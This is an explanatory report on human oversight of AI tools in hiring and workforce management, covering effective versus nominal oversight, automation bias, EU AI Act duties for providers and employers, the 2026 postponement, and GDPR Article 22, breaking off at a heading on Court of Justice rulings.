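# Human Oversight of AI in Employment Decisions: What It Means, What the Law Requires and Who Knows About It

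## What human oversight means when AI helps decide about jobs

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct and stop an AI system while it is in use. Employers use AI systems to screen and score applicants, assign work, measure performance, and inform decisions about promotion and dismissal. Because mistakes by these systems can lead to someone losing or being refused a job, lawmakers in several parts of the world have required human oversight. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI used in employment.

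Human oversight can refer to very different activities. A recruiter who reads every application with a score beside it oversees AI, and so does a technician who checks once a month whether the scores differ between men and women. On paper, so does a manager who approves four hundred automated rejections in a morning. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight has to be deliberate, which means somebody must assign the role to particular people, train them for it and give them a place in the organisation. On that view, a manager who happens to notice an odd score has done something useful, but that is not yet oversight.

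### Where AI acts on an applicant and an employee

Take an invented insurance company, a woman who might apply there as a claims handler, and a man who already does that job.

AI may affect the applicant before she knows the vacancy exists, because advertising software chooses who sees it. A person can check which groups saw the vacancy and which targeting settings produced any imbalance. This check matters because there is no individual decision to review, and someone who never saw the advertisement cannot complain about it. Once she applies, software may compare her CV with the job requirements and rank it or reject it. A person could read every CV, or a sample from below the cut-off, where the wrongly rejected applicants are. A person could also question the criteria, such as whether a two-year gap in employment should lower an applicant's score. If she gets further, software may score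 her recorded answers to set questions, and a reviewer can check that score against the recording.

Employees encounter such systems every working day. Interviewers for *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) asked workers about eight managerial tasks that a device may perform with little or no human input, including setting rosters, allocating tasks, dictating the pace of work, ranking colleagues on a leaderboard and cancelling the shifts of people whose rating falls too low. Allocation decisions are small and numerous, so no supervisor could approve every claim file the software assigns. But a supervisor can watch how the workload is spread across the team and change a roster that clashes with a hospital appointment.

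Evaluation is different because the manager often knows things that aren't in the data. If the software counts claims closed per week, an employee who spent a month training a newcomer will score lower. To oversee the evaluation, the manager must know what the figure counts and have the chance to take such facts into account. Earlier errors then carry over into promotion decisions. A reviewer who only compares a shortlist with the past scores it was based on will find that they match. To find the errors, the reviewer would have to examine how the scores were produced and who is missing from the list. Dismissals are rare and serious, so a manager has time to investigate each one and hear the employee before anything takes effect. The exception is when software acts before a manager has reviewed the case. If it cancels shifts, for example, a worker can lose his income without anyone having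 decided to dismiss him.

Algorithmic management is researchers' term for using software, whether or not it counts as AI, to assign, monitor or evaluate work. It affects a sizeable minority of workers in the EU. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), which draws on the same 70,316 telephone interviews as Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, reports that algorithmic systems set the schedules of 24% of workers and allocate tasks to 21%. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from the EU agency Eurofound, uses the agency's European Working Conditions Survey 2024. It reports that 10% of employees say a computer program determines their hours, 18% say one allocates their tasks and 19% say one monitors their performance. The two surveys' figures are close for tasks but far apart for hours, probably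 in large part because the questions were worded differently. The Joint Research Centre's interviewers asked, yes or no, whether rosters come to the worker automatically "via a device", and someone whose manager writes the roster and publishes it in an app might well say yes. Eurofound asked to what extent a program determines when people work, and counted those who answered "to a large extent" or "to some extent". Eurofound also treats performance monitoring as a form of algorithmic management, while the Joint Research Centre classifies digital monitoring separately. Neither set of figures covers job applicants or separates AI from ordinary software.

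### Deciding, monitoring and reviewing

A person can decide every case, with the system only making recommendations. This looks like the strongest protection available, because nothing happens to the applicant until the recruiter acts. It is also the most expensive, and it weakens as recruiters have to settle more cases an hour, because they have less time to form a view that could differ from the recommendation.

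A person can instead let the system run, monitor it, and step in when something looks wrong. Gaube and colleagues describe this as a loop in which the overseer gathers information, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then watches the effect. Monitoring works only if the relevant signs are available and the overseer notices them and reads them correctly. Intervention requires an overseer who is able to act and an action that is feasible at that moment. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish between levels of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight works over days or weeks, using accumulated data, and may lead to retraining the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. These are roles, so one person may hold several, and a recruiter who uses a scoring tool may also be its real-time overseer.

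Review after a complaint begins only when the affected person objects. The complainant can help the reviewer because they usually know facts that the system did not have. But this kind of review helps only people who know that software played a part and think an objection is worth the trouble. An applicant who receives a two-line rejection has little information on which to base an objection. People already in work may also lack a clear way to object. In Eurofound's *A new world of work*, which reports first findings from the 2024 survey, 26% of workers said that a computer program decides some elements of their work. Just over half of these, or 15% of all workers, said there was a clear procedure for raising a disagreement.

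### Effective and nominal oversight

Oversight is effective when the overseer has the information, competence, time and authority to change a result, and does change it when it is wrong. It is nominal when a person is formally responsible for oversight but the system's output determines the decision. The number of overrides is not enough to distinguish the two, because a reviewer who accepts 98 out of 100 recommendations may be approving them without scrutiny or may be overseeing a good system.

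According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an intervention that the workplace disregards by default. A recruiter has only a pseudo-option if their overrides go to a department head who routinely restores the original ranking. An option still counts as real if using it is burdensome or unpopular.

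Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The overseer does not need perfect knowledge but must know about the inputs. A recruiter who understands what a score of 62 means, but does not know that it came from a garbled transcript, knows too little to correct it.

Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines it, as does work so uneventful that the mind drifts. Finally, an overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other legitimate interests. A racist overseeing university admissions could have all the necessary power and knowledge but would use them to make things worse. Employers influence both self-control and intentions through job design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*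 (2025) connects self-control with stimulating tasks and autonomy, and suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, though no designer can rule out bad ones. Badly designed oversight jobs can also lead some people to override outputs in order to feel needed, which is the opposite of rubber-stamping.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right aims. On this account, a manager who signs rejections without the time or information to question them is not morally responsible for the errors. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice in a drone scenario felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. This finding fits the theory, although it concerns how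 people felt, and about a drone crash rather than a hiring decision. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations may blame the overseer anyway.

Words like "sufficient" and "fitting" in the account are deliberately vague, since a warehouse robot and a CV screener call for different things, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough. The account is also close to circular. If sufficient knowledge includes knowing that a risk is present and how to avert it, then a willing and able person with that knowledge will of course avert it. It is harder to establish whether real reviewers ever have that knowledge. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a better test, but it is difficult to run in hiring because an employer almost never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. The four conditions are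 therefore most useful earlier, when an employer is designing the arrangement or an outsider is looking for its weak points.

### The conditions applied to an interview score

Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring example in which applicants film themselves answering interview questions. One module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants and their responses, produces a suitability score from 0 to 100 percent. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview, but is free to ignore them. The transcription module is known to make errors when the audio is poor, and more of them when the applicant's first language is also not English. These errors can lower the score, so an applicant may miss out on an interview because of a bad microphone.

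Three kinds of people oversee the system. The hiring manager has a warning tool that tracks audio quality and the rate of wrongly transcribed words, and can set a score aside and assess the applicant independently. A technician has a dashboard of performance benchmarks and fairness metrics. Compliance officers judge whether problems others report amount to unfairness. Both the technician and the compliance officers can stop the evaluation module altogether.

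In principle, the manager has ample causal power over each case, but using it takes time. If 300 people each recorded fifteen minutes of answers, watching everything would take 75 hours. Gaube and colleagues list the number of applicants and the shortage of time as reasons why a bad score might go unnoticed. The workload also makes self-control harder, since watching forty recordings in one sitting would strain anyone's attention.

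The manager can detect only some of the system's faults. The warning tool exposes a garbled transcript, but a clean transcript can still receive an unfair score if the evaluation module learned a bias from those 1,000 earlier applicants. The technician can see the resulting difference between groups, but the manager cannot, because they review one applicant at a time. The manager may also miss garbled transcripts, because transcription errors push applicants towards the bottom of the ranking and someone choosing whom to interview naturally starts at the top.

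The manager's intentions may be the weakest point. The manager answers to a group leader for completing the task successfully and quickly, as measured by time-to-hire and the later performance of the people hired. Discrimination is listed as a risk, but neither measure includes it. Sterz and colleagues describe almost exactly this conflict. An HR manager who is supposed to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness will hesitate when the correction means inviting someone who looks weaker.

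The hiring manager alone meets the four conditions only in part. The arrangement as a whole meets them more fully, provided each overseer passes on what he or she finds. That is not guaranteed. When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles in this case, they found a risk that responsibility would be lost between two formally designated overseers.

### Automation bias

A reviewer can have all the necessary information on the screen and still not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and to overlook evidence against it. In the definition that Sterz and colleagues quote, the output becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This happens mainly because it is rational to attend to other work when a tool is right nearly every time, not because reviewers are lazy. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become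 what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". Improving a system can therefore make reviewers less likely to catch the errors that remain.

A related effect, anchoring, affects even reviewers who open the file. Someone who has seen a low score tends to notice whatever agrees with it. One remedy is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the output. This seems to partly counter the effect, although people like the system less for it. Another idea is to have a second tool pick out the applicants whose scores were plainly fair, so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest. This saves time, but reviewers then have to rely on the second tool, because nobody looks at the cases it clears. People who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, make the opposite mistake and override outputs that were accurate and fair. How strongly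 any of this affects recruiters has to be tested in experiments.

### What oversight is for

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main objective of oversight, and mention accuracy, trust, autonomy and accountability among the alternatives. In employment, people usually want oversight for one of four reasons: to catch errors, to prevent discrimination, to make someone accountable, or to respect the dignity of the person being judged. An arrangement that serves one of these purposes can fail to serve another.

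Suppose a scoring tool marks applicants with a foreign accent five points too low on average. A careful reviewer checking individual cases will correct the occasional wild result but miss this bias, because it doesn't make any single score look absurd. A technician comparing group averages has a good chance of finding the bias, but that comparison won't help an applicant whose recording cut out halfway through.

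Oversight can also provide accountability without improving accuracy. If a named manager must sign every dismissal, the employee has someone to hold to account, but the manager cannot catch errors without seeing what the score is based on. Accountability requirements may even discourage corrections. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may let an output stand because they doubt they could explain rejecting it. How much understanding and influence an overseer needs also depends on the purpose of the oversight. *Don't blame me* argues that preventing ethically bad outcomes takes real understanding and a real choice, whereas limited knowledge and influence may matter less where the aim is only better performance.

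Dignity has the least to do with accuracy. An employee facing dismissal can reasonably want a person to hear him out, even if that person then agrees with the software. A system under excellent statistical monitoring might make very few mistakes without any worker ever getting to speak to a person.

European employers and unions put both concerns in writing before the AI Act existed. In June 2020, the employers' organisations BusinessEurope, SMEunited and CEEP and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) concluded the European social partners' *Framework Agreement on Digitalisation*. ETUC's *European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation Interpretation Guide* (2022) dates the negotiations from June 2019 to March 2020. The agreement covers workers and employers in the public and private sectors, including online platforms where an employment relationship exists. One section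 sets out the "human in control" principle. According to a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, the use of AI should follow that principle and be safe, fair and transparent. A separate section on dignity covers surveillance and calls for clear rules on workers' personal data. The agreement is not legislation. The signatories' members agreed to implement it themselves at European, national, sectoral and company level, so what "in control" means in a particular workplace depends heavily on what the employer and workers' representatives there have put in place.

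## What the EU AI Act requires of software makers and employers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law, unlike the social partners' agreement. The provider, the company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, must design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer, here the employer, must assign suitable people to oversee it. These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them for employment tools until 2 December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would otherwise have begun.

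### Which employment tools are high-risk

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III. Point 4 of that annex covers employment. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, in particular placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Point 4(b) covers decisions on the terms of a working relationship, promotion and termination. It also covers allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating performance and behaviour. The software must also be an AI system, which means that it infers from its input how to produce an output. A fixed rule that rejects every applicant without a driving licence would probably fall outside the Act.

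The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, shows how the Commission would apply the list. Task-allocation software would be covered if it uses facts about a worker's conduct or character, but not if it uses only neutral external facts. For example, software that gives the next insurance claim to whoever is free would be outside the list, while software that saves the best claims for the handlers who answer e-mails fastest would be on it. Some of the software counted in the survey figures on task allocation will therefore never come under the high-risk rules.

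Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, or prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make. A system that detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, can also qualify, as long as it does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights. In recruitment, its draft exempts tools that propose interview slots, check a lawyer's bar membership against the official register, or file the contents of CVs in a searchable database. Scoring or ranking does not count as a narrow procedural task because it involves a value judgement.

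A system that profiles people does not qualify for any exception. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement. A CV ranker estimates how well a person would suit a job, so its provider would find it hard to argue that it does not profile people.

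The same rule can apply to tools that an employer buys to supervise its reviewers. One example in the draft is software that looks for departures from a firm's usual hiring patterns and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process. It stays high-risk because it profiles the recruiters, but a retrospective audit of anonymised hiring decisions can be exempt. The difference matters to an employer who wants to find out which of its managers approve every recommendation.

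Providers can't avoid the classification by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. In the recorded-interview system that Gaube and colleagues described, the transcription module might pass as a narrow procedural task on its own. But it feeds a module that scores suitability, and the European Commission would treat the two as one system.

### Why a human in the loop does not change the class

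On the European Commission's reading, the classification of screening software depends on what the system is for. Vendors often stress that their product only recommends and that a recruiter decides, but this changes neither the system's purpose nor its classification. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so a provider cannot also use it to avoid that classification. In borderline cases, human involvement can be evidence that the software's own task is procedural or preparatory. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* draws the same lesson for employers.

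The draft's examples take some account of nominal oversight. In one, software gives applicants a risk rating based on background checks, and recruiters may drop those rated "high risk" before anyone opens their files. The process formally includes human review, but the rating heavily influences who advances. In another, a ride-hailing platform sets drivers' pay by algorithm under formal human oversight, and appeals rarely change anything. Both systems are high-risk. In the Commission's view, point 4(b) also covers cases where a person formally takes the decision but relies significantly on the system's output.

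An employer may become a provider without meaning to, for example when a recruiter pastes forty CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best five. If the chatbot's maker has clearly and consistently excluded such uses, the employer has changed the system's purpose, and Article 25 may give the employer the provider's duties, including the duty to design for oversight. If the maker has presented the chatbot as suitable for almost any use, the draft would treat the chatbot itself as high-risk, and its maker would have those duties.

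The European Commission states that the draft guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. The compliance company Secure Privacy still expects market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, to use them as a starting point. It also reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final text by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The draft's status hardly matters for CV rankers, which the wording of Annex III already covers, but it matters more for borderline tools, where the draft relies on phrases such as "appreciably influences" that a final version could narrow or broaden.

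The provider initially classifies its own system. A provider that claims an exception must document its reasoning before the product goes on sale and register the product in an EU database, where employers can look it up. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration entry but kept the duty to register. An authority that disagrees with the classification can order the provider to comply, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

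### What Article 14 would demand of a CV ranker

Suppose the insurance company buys a tool that gives each CV a score out of 100 and lists applicants from highest to lowest. Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. If the instructions tell recruiters to look at the whole list, any provider could foresee that a recruiter might misuse the tool by reading only the first page.

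The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The people overseeing the tool must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation. For the CV ranker, this means the provider has to explain which things the score compares and where it performs badly, for instance on foreign qualifications or on two-column layouts that scramble the text. To monitor the tool, somebody also needs to see the scores across the whole pool, so that they can notice if, for instance, an update has lowered the scores of everyone with a career break.

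Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. This is weaker than it sounds, since a person can know about the bias and still succumb to it. A provider might try to satisfy the requirement with an on-screen warning. A more serious attempt would have recruiters record a first impression before they see the score, or would occasionally show them a CV with a deliberately wrong score to see whether they notice. The article does not require either technique, or require the provider to measure how often reviewers accept bad recommendations.

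The next ability is to interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 could mean a 62% match with the job description, a place in the ranking of this week's applicants, or an estimated chance of passing the probation period. A recruiter who confuses these will misjudge how far apart two applicants are. The tool should also show which factors affected the score most. If a recruiter can see that an applicant lost 20 points because the software could not find an end date for their last job, they can check the CV in seconds. The article refers to the interpretation tools and methods "available", so a provider could argue that its model does not allow much explanation.

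The overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter therefore needs to be able to open the CVs at the bottom of the list, move an applicant up, and fill a vacancy without the tool. Some ordinary design choices would make this harder. If the software hides every applicant who scores below 50, the recruiter cannot override those scores. If it sends rejections itself, the recruiter can only reverse them afterwards, when the applicant may already have taken another job.

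Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state. The term "safe state" fits physical machinery better than software that ranks applicants. For recruitment software, it would presumably mean that waiting applications stay in the queue, nobody is rejected and no deadline passes unnoticed. An employer that pauses the tool halfway through a hiring round also has to decide what to do with the scores the tool has already produced.

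These abilities cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. The software maker cannot control whether the overseer is too tired to use them or has a manager who rewards speed. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones can need an independent assessor before they go on sale, so the maker of a CV ranker assesses its own design for compliance.

### What the employer must do

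Article 26 sets out the employer's duties, including the duty to use the system in line with the provider's instructions. An inspector can check compliance more easily when those instructions are specific, such as "read a weekly sample of CVs from below the cut-off" rather than "a human should review the results".

The employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Competence to oversee a CV ranker would include knowing the job as well as the software, since someone who has never handled a claim can't tell which gaps in a CV matter. Authority means the recruiter's override stands. Time is not on the list, but one could argue that support includes enough minutes per application, and that a manager with four hundred rejections to approve in a morning lacks that support. An employer who disagrees could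 point to Article 26(3), which leaves employers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

The employer must monitor the tool while it is running, following the instructions. If the employer has reason to think that the tool presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use. The employer must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. For the insurer, that would include the job description that the software compares with each CV.

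Employers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. These logs may be the only way to find out what score an applicant received and whether anyone opened the file before the rejection went out. Six months is a short time for an applicant who first has to find out that software was involved and then find a lawyer.

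The Act imposes two separate duties to give notice. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to it. Any right to be consulted or to refuse has to come from other law. Job applicants fall under Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. That paragraph does not specify when the notice must arrive or what it must contain, so a sentence in the online application form may be enough. Such a sentence would tell the applicant that software is used, but not who oversees it or how to reach that person.

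Under Article 27, public employers must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and describe in the assessment how they will carry out human oversight. Most private employers are exempt.

### Whether a person must make each hiring decision

The Act does not expressly require a human to make every hiring decision, or any other particular decision about a worker. Several provisions support this reading. Article 14(1) requires systems to be built so that people *can* effectively oversee them. Article 14(3) ties the oversight measures to the system's level of autonomy, which would be odd if no system were allowed to act without a person. Annex III lists systems intended "to make decisions" about working terms, promotion and termination, and Article 26(11) covers systems that make decisions as well as those that assist with them.

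Article 14(5) is the clearest sign that the legislators chose not to require human confirmation of each hiring or dismissal decision. They did require it for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The European Commission takes a similar view in its draft, where it notes that using AI to manage the workforce or make decisions about it is not in itself unlawful under the Act.

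An authority could still reasonably conclude that effective oversight of software that rejects applicants within seconds of their applying requires a person to look at each rejection before it goes out. The overseer must be able to disregard the output in *any* particular situation, and the measures must be commensurate with the risk. Without that review, nobody can disregard the output before it takes effect, and reversing a rejection does little for the applicant once someone else has the job. But this conclusion would apply to one product and its risks, and another authority might accept daily checks of the rejected applications instead.

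On balance, the insurer could let its software reject the lowest-scoring applicants without breaching the AI Act, provided that trained people monitor the process and can reopen any case in time to change the outcome. This does not settle whether Article 22 of the GDPR allows it.

The Act also sets no minimum for how many outputs a person must examine, how long they spend on each, or how often they disagree. A recruiter who accepts every recommendation for a year does not break any rule by doing that alone. To prove a breach, an authority would have to show that the recruiter lacked competence, authority or support, or that the product made real oversight impossible.

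### Explanations, AI literacy and fines

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system. It covers nearly every Annex III category, including employment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For example, a rejected applicant could learn that the software ranked her 212th and that the recruiter opened only the top fifty files. The article does not entitle her to a fresh review by a person, though the explanation may give her grounds to ask for one under another law.

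Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to any employer that uses AI, including those that use no high-risk systems. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's legislators softened this duty in 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The legislators explained that stringent obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The change will matter less for people who oversee high-risk tools once Article 26 applies, because they must then have the necessary competence. Until then, the softer duty is the only one in the Act that concerns their training.

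Employers that breach Article 26 and providers that breach their duties, including the duty to satisfy Article 14, risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendment extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. The Act sets no EU-wide maximum specifically for breaches of Article 4 or Article 86, so those penalties depend on national law.

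### What applies now, and what the postponement changed

The 2026 amendment postponed the application of Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the high-risk classification, Article 14 and Article 26. It left most other dates unchanged. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that much of the Act already applies, so describing the amendment simply as a postponement is incomplete.

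| Rule | Start date for employment tools |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, in softer form since 27 July 2026 |
| Telling people that they are interacting with an AI system (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| High-risk classification, design for oversight, employers' duties (Articles 6, 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
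| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The ban on emotion recognition has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Outside these, human oversight does not make such a system lawful, and the European Commission says explicitly that no safeguards can lift a prohibition. Article 5 therefore prohibits interview software that claims to read enthusiasm from an employee's or applicant's face, even if a person carefully reviews its results. Under the rule on interaction, an applicant interviewed by an avatar must be told that it is not a person.

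Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, belongs to a different chapter, so the amendment did not move its date. But it covers only decisions that rest on high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, does not apply to employment tools until December 2027. An employer who received a request today would probably argue that the right does not yet cover these tools, and that argument is plausible.

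Many tools will stay outside the rules even after that date. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market by then, including employers as well as software makers, only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. According to the recitals, the law's non-binding introduction, what counts is the date when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. An employer could therefore buy a CV ranker in 2029 and have none of the Article 26 duties, as long as the provider sold the first copy before December 2027 and has not significantly changed the design since. How long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. A vendor that retrains its model every few months may lose it quickly. Vendors with stable products have a reason to launch before the deadline and leave the design alone.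 Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The main argument for delay was a lack of preparation. In the recitals, the legislators cite late technical standards and guidance, the slow appointment of national authorities, and higher compliance costs than they had expected. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) also thought the missing guidance and standards made the August 2026 deadline unrealistic for many businesses, but urged them to start work at once because auditing existing systems and preparing documentation takes time. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the consumer organisation BEUC objected that the deal weakened key protections. The technology industry associations CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE complained that it was a missed opportunity to simplify the rules further.

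The lack of technical standards is a stronger reason to delay the duties of software makers than those of employers. A software maker has to turn "effectively overseen" into product features and would like to know what an authority will accept. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses a ranking tool, or to let its recruiters overrule one. Some of the employer's duties depend on the software maker's instructions, so starting them earlier would have caused difficulties. But the legislators could have let the duty to notify applicants start before the rest. Applicants will now wait another sixteen months for a notice that takes little effort to give.

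### Standards and guidance on oversight

A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. For Article 14, such a standard could settle practical matters like what a reviewer's screen has to show, but none is available yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. One harmonised standard, on providers' quality management systems, came out in October 2026, but the others, including the work on human oversight, were still in development.

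The amendment sets fixed new dates that do not depend on the standards, so The Legal 500 warns companies against planning on another extension. If the oversight standard is late again, in December 2027 providers will face much the same uncertainty that led the EU to postpone the rules. They could still comply by other means, but they would have to persuade an authority of their compliance without the presumption of conformity.

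The way CEN and CENELEC write these standards has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who examines complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness. Whoever drafts the standard will largely decide what a CV ranker needs for people to oversee it "effectively", so job applicants and workers have an interest in seeing how the standard is written.

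Official guidance on the oversight duties is missing as well. The Act already required the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 14. The 2026 amendment extended this requirement to the employer's duties in Article 26, without a specific deadline. The Commission has finished its guidelines on the transparency rules in Article 50, which Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) dates to 12 November, but it seems to have issued none on Articles 14 and 26 by early December. This guidance may matter more to employers than the standards, which are mainly for providers. A standard might specify that the recruiter needs a button for overruling the score, but it is unlikely to cover how many applications the insurer's recruiter can properly review in an hour.

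## What EU data protection, platform work and labour law add

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act's duties for employment tools have not yet begun, so for now Article 22 largely determines whether the insurer may let software reject its lowest-scoring applicants. The AI Act classifies a system by its purpose, whereas whether Article 22 applies depends on how an employer reached a particular decision about one person.

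### When Article 22 of the GDPR applies

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if that decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

A filter that moves a CV into a folder nobody opens has made a decision, even if no rejection e-mail is sent. Under the GDPR, a decision is based "solely" on automated processing if it involves no meaningful human involvement. A dismissal has legal effects because it ends a contract. Rejecting an applicant ends no contract, but the EU's data protection authorities consider the denial of a job opportunity similarly significant. Their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, took this view in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. The GDPR's recitals also give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Smaller decisions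 are harder to classify. Assigning one claim file to one employee rather than another is unlikely to qualify, but months of assignments that reduce someone's bonus might.

A decision that meets these conditions is unlawful unless it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information.

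Employers will find it hard to rely on consent. The European Data Protection Board doubts that current or future employees can freely refuse an employer's request. An applicant who could choose a human assessment at no disadvantage might be able to consent freely, but ticking a compulsory box on the application form would not be free consent.

Necessity is the more promising exception for recruiters. The Working Party thought it might cover an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one vacancy and cannot practically identify suitable candidates without first screening them automatically. But the automated decision is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. An employer with two hundred applications would struggle to show that its staff could not read them all.

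When an employer relies on necessity or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. According to the Working Party, the reviewer must be able to change the result and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. The GDPR's general deadline for answering such requests is one month, which can be extended by two more months in complex cases, so the employer may well have filled the vacancy before the applicant gets an answer.

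These rights apply in addition to an exception and cannot replace one. An employer that automatically rejects people and offers human review to anyone who complains still needs to show necessity, consent or legal authorisation for the original rejection.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

Under the Working Party's guidelines, a controller (the organisation responsible for the data processing) cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. A decision falls outside Article 22 only if the person reviewing it has the authority and competence to change it. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data, and the controller should record how far people are involved and at what stage.

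Article 26 of the AI Act also refers to authority and competence, but the GDPR test concerns what happened in the individual case. A well-trained recruiter with full authority who never opened an applicant's file was not meaningfully involved in the rejection. The guidelines set no minimum time per file and no expected rate of disagreement. The Dutch data protection authority went somewhat further in a March 2025 consultation document, saying that time pressure and an unclear interface can undermine human intervention. An inspector could check for both without guessing what a reviewer was thinking.

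### Two Court of Justice rulings on scores

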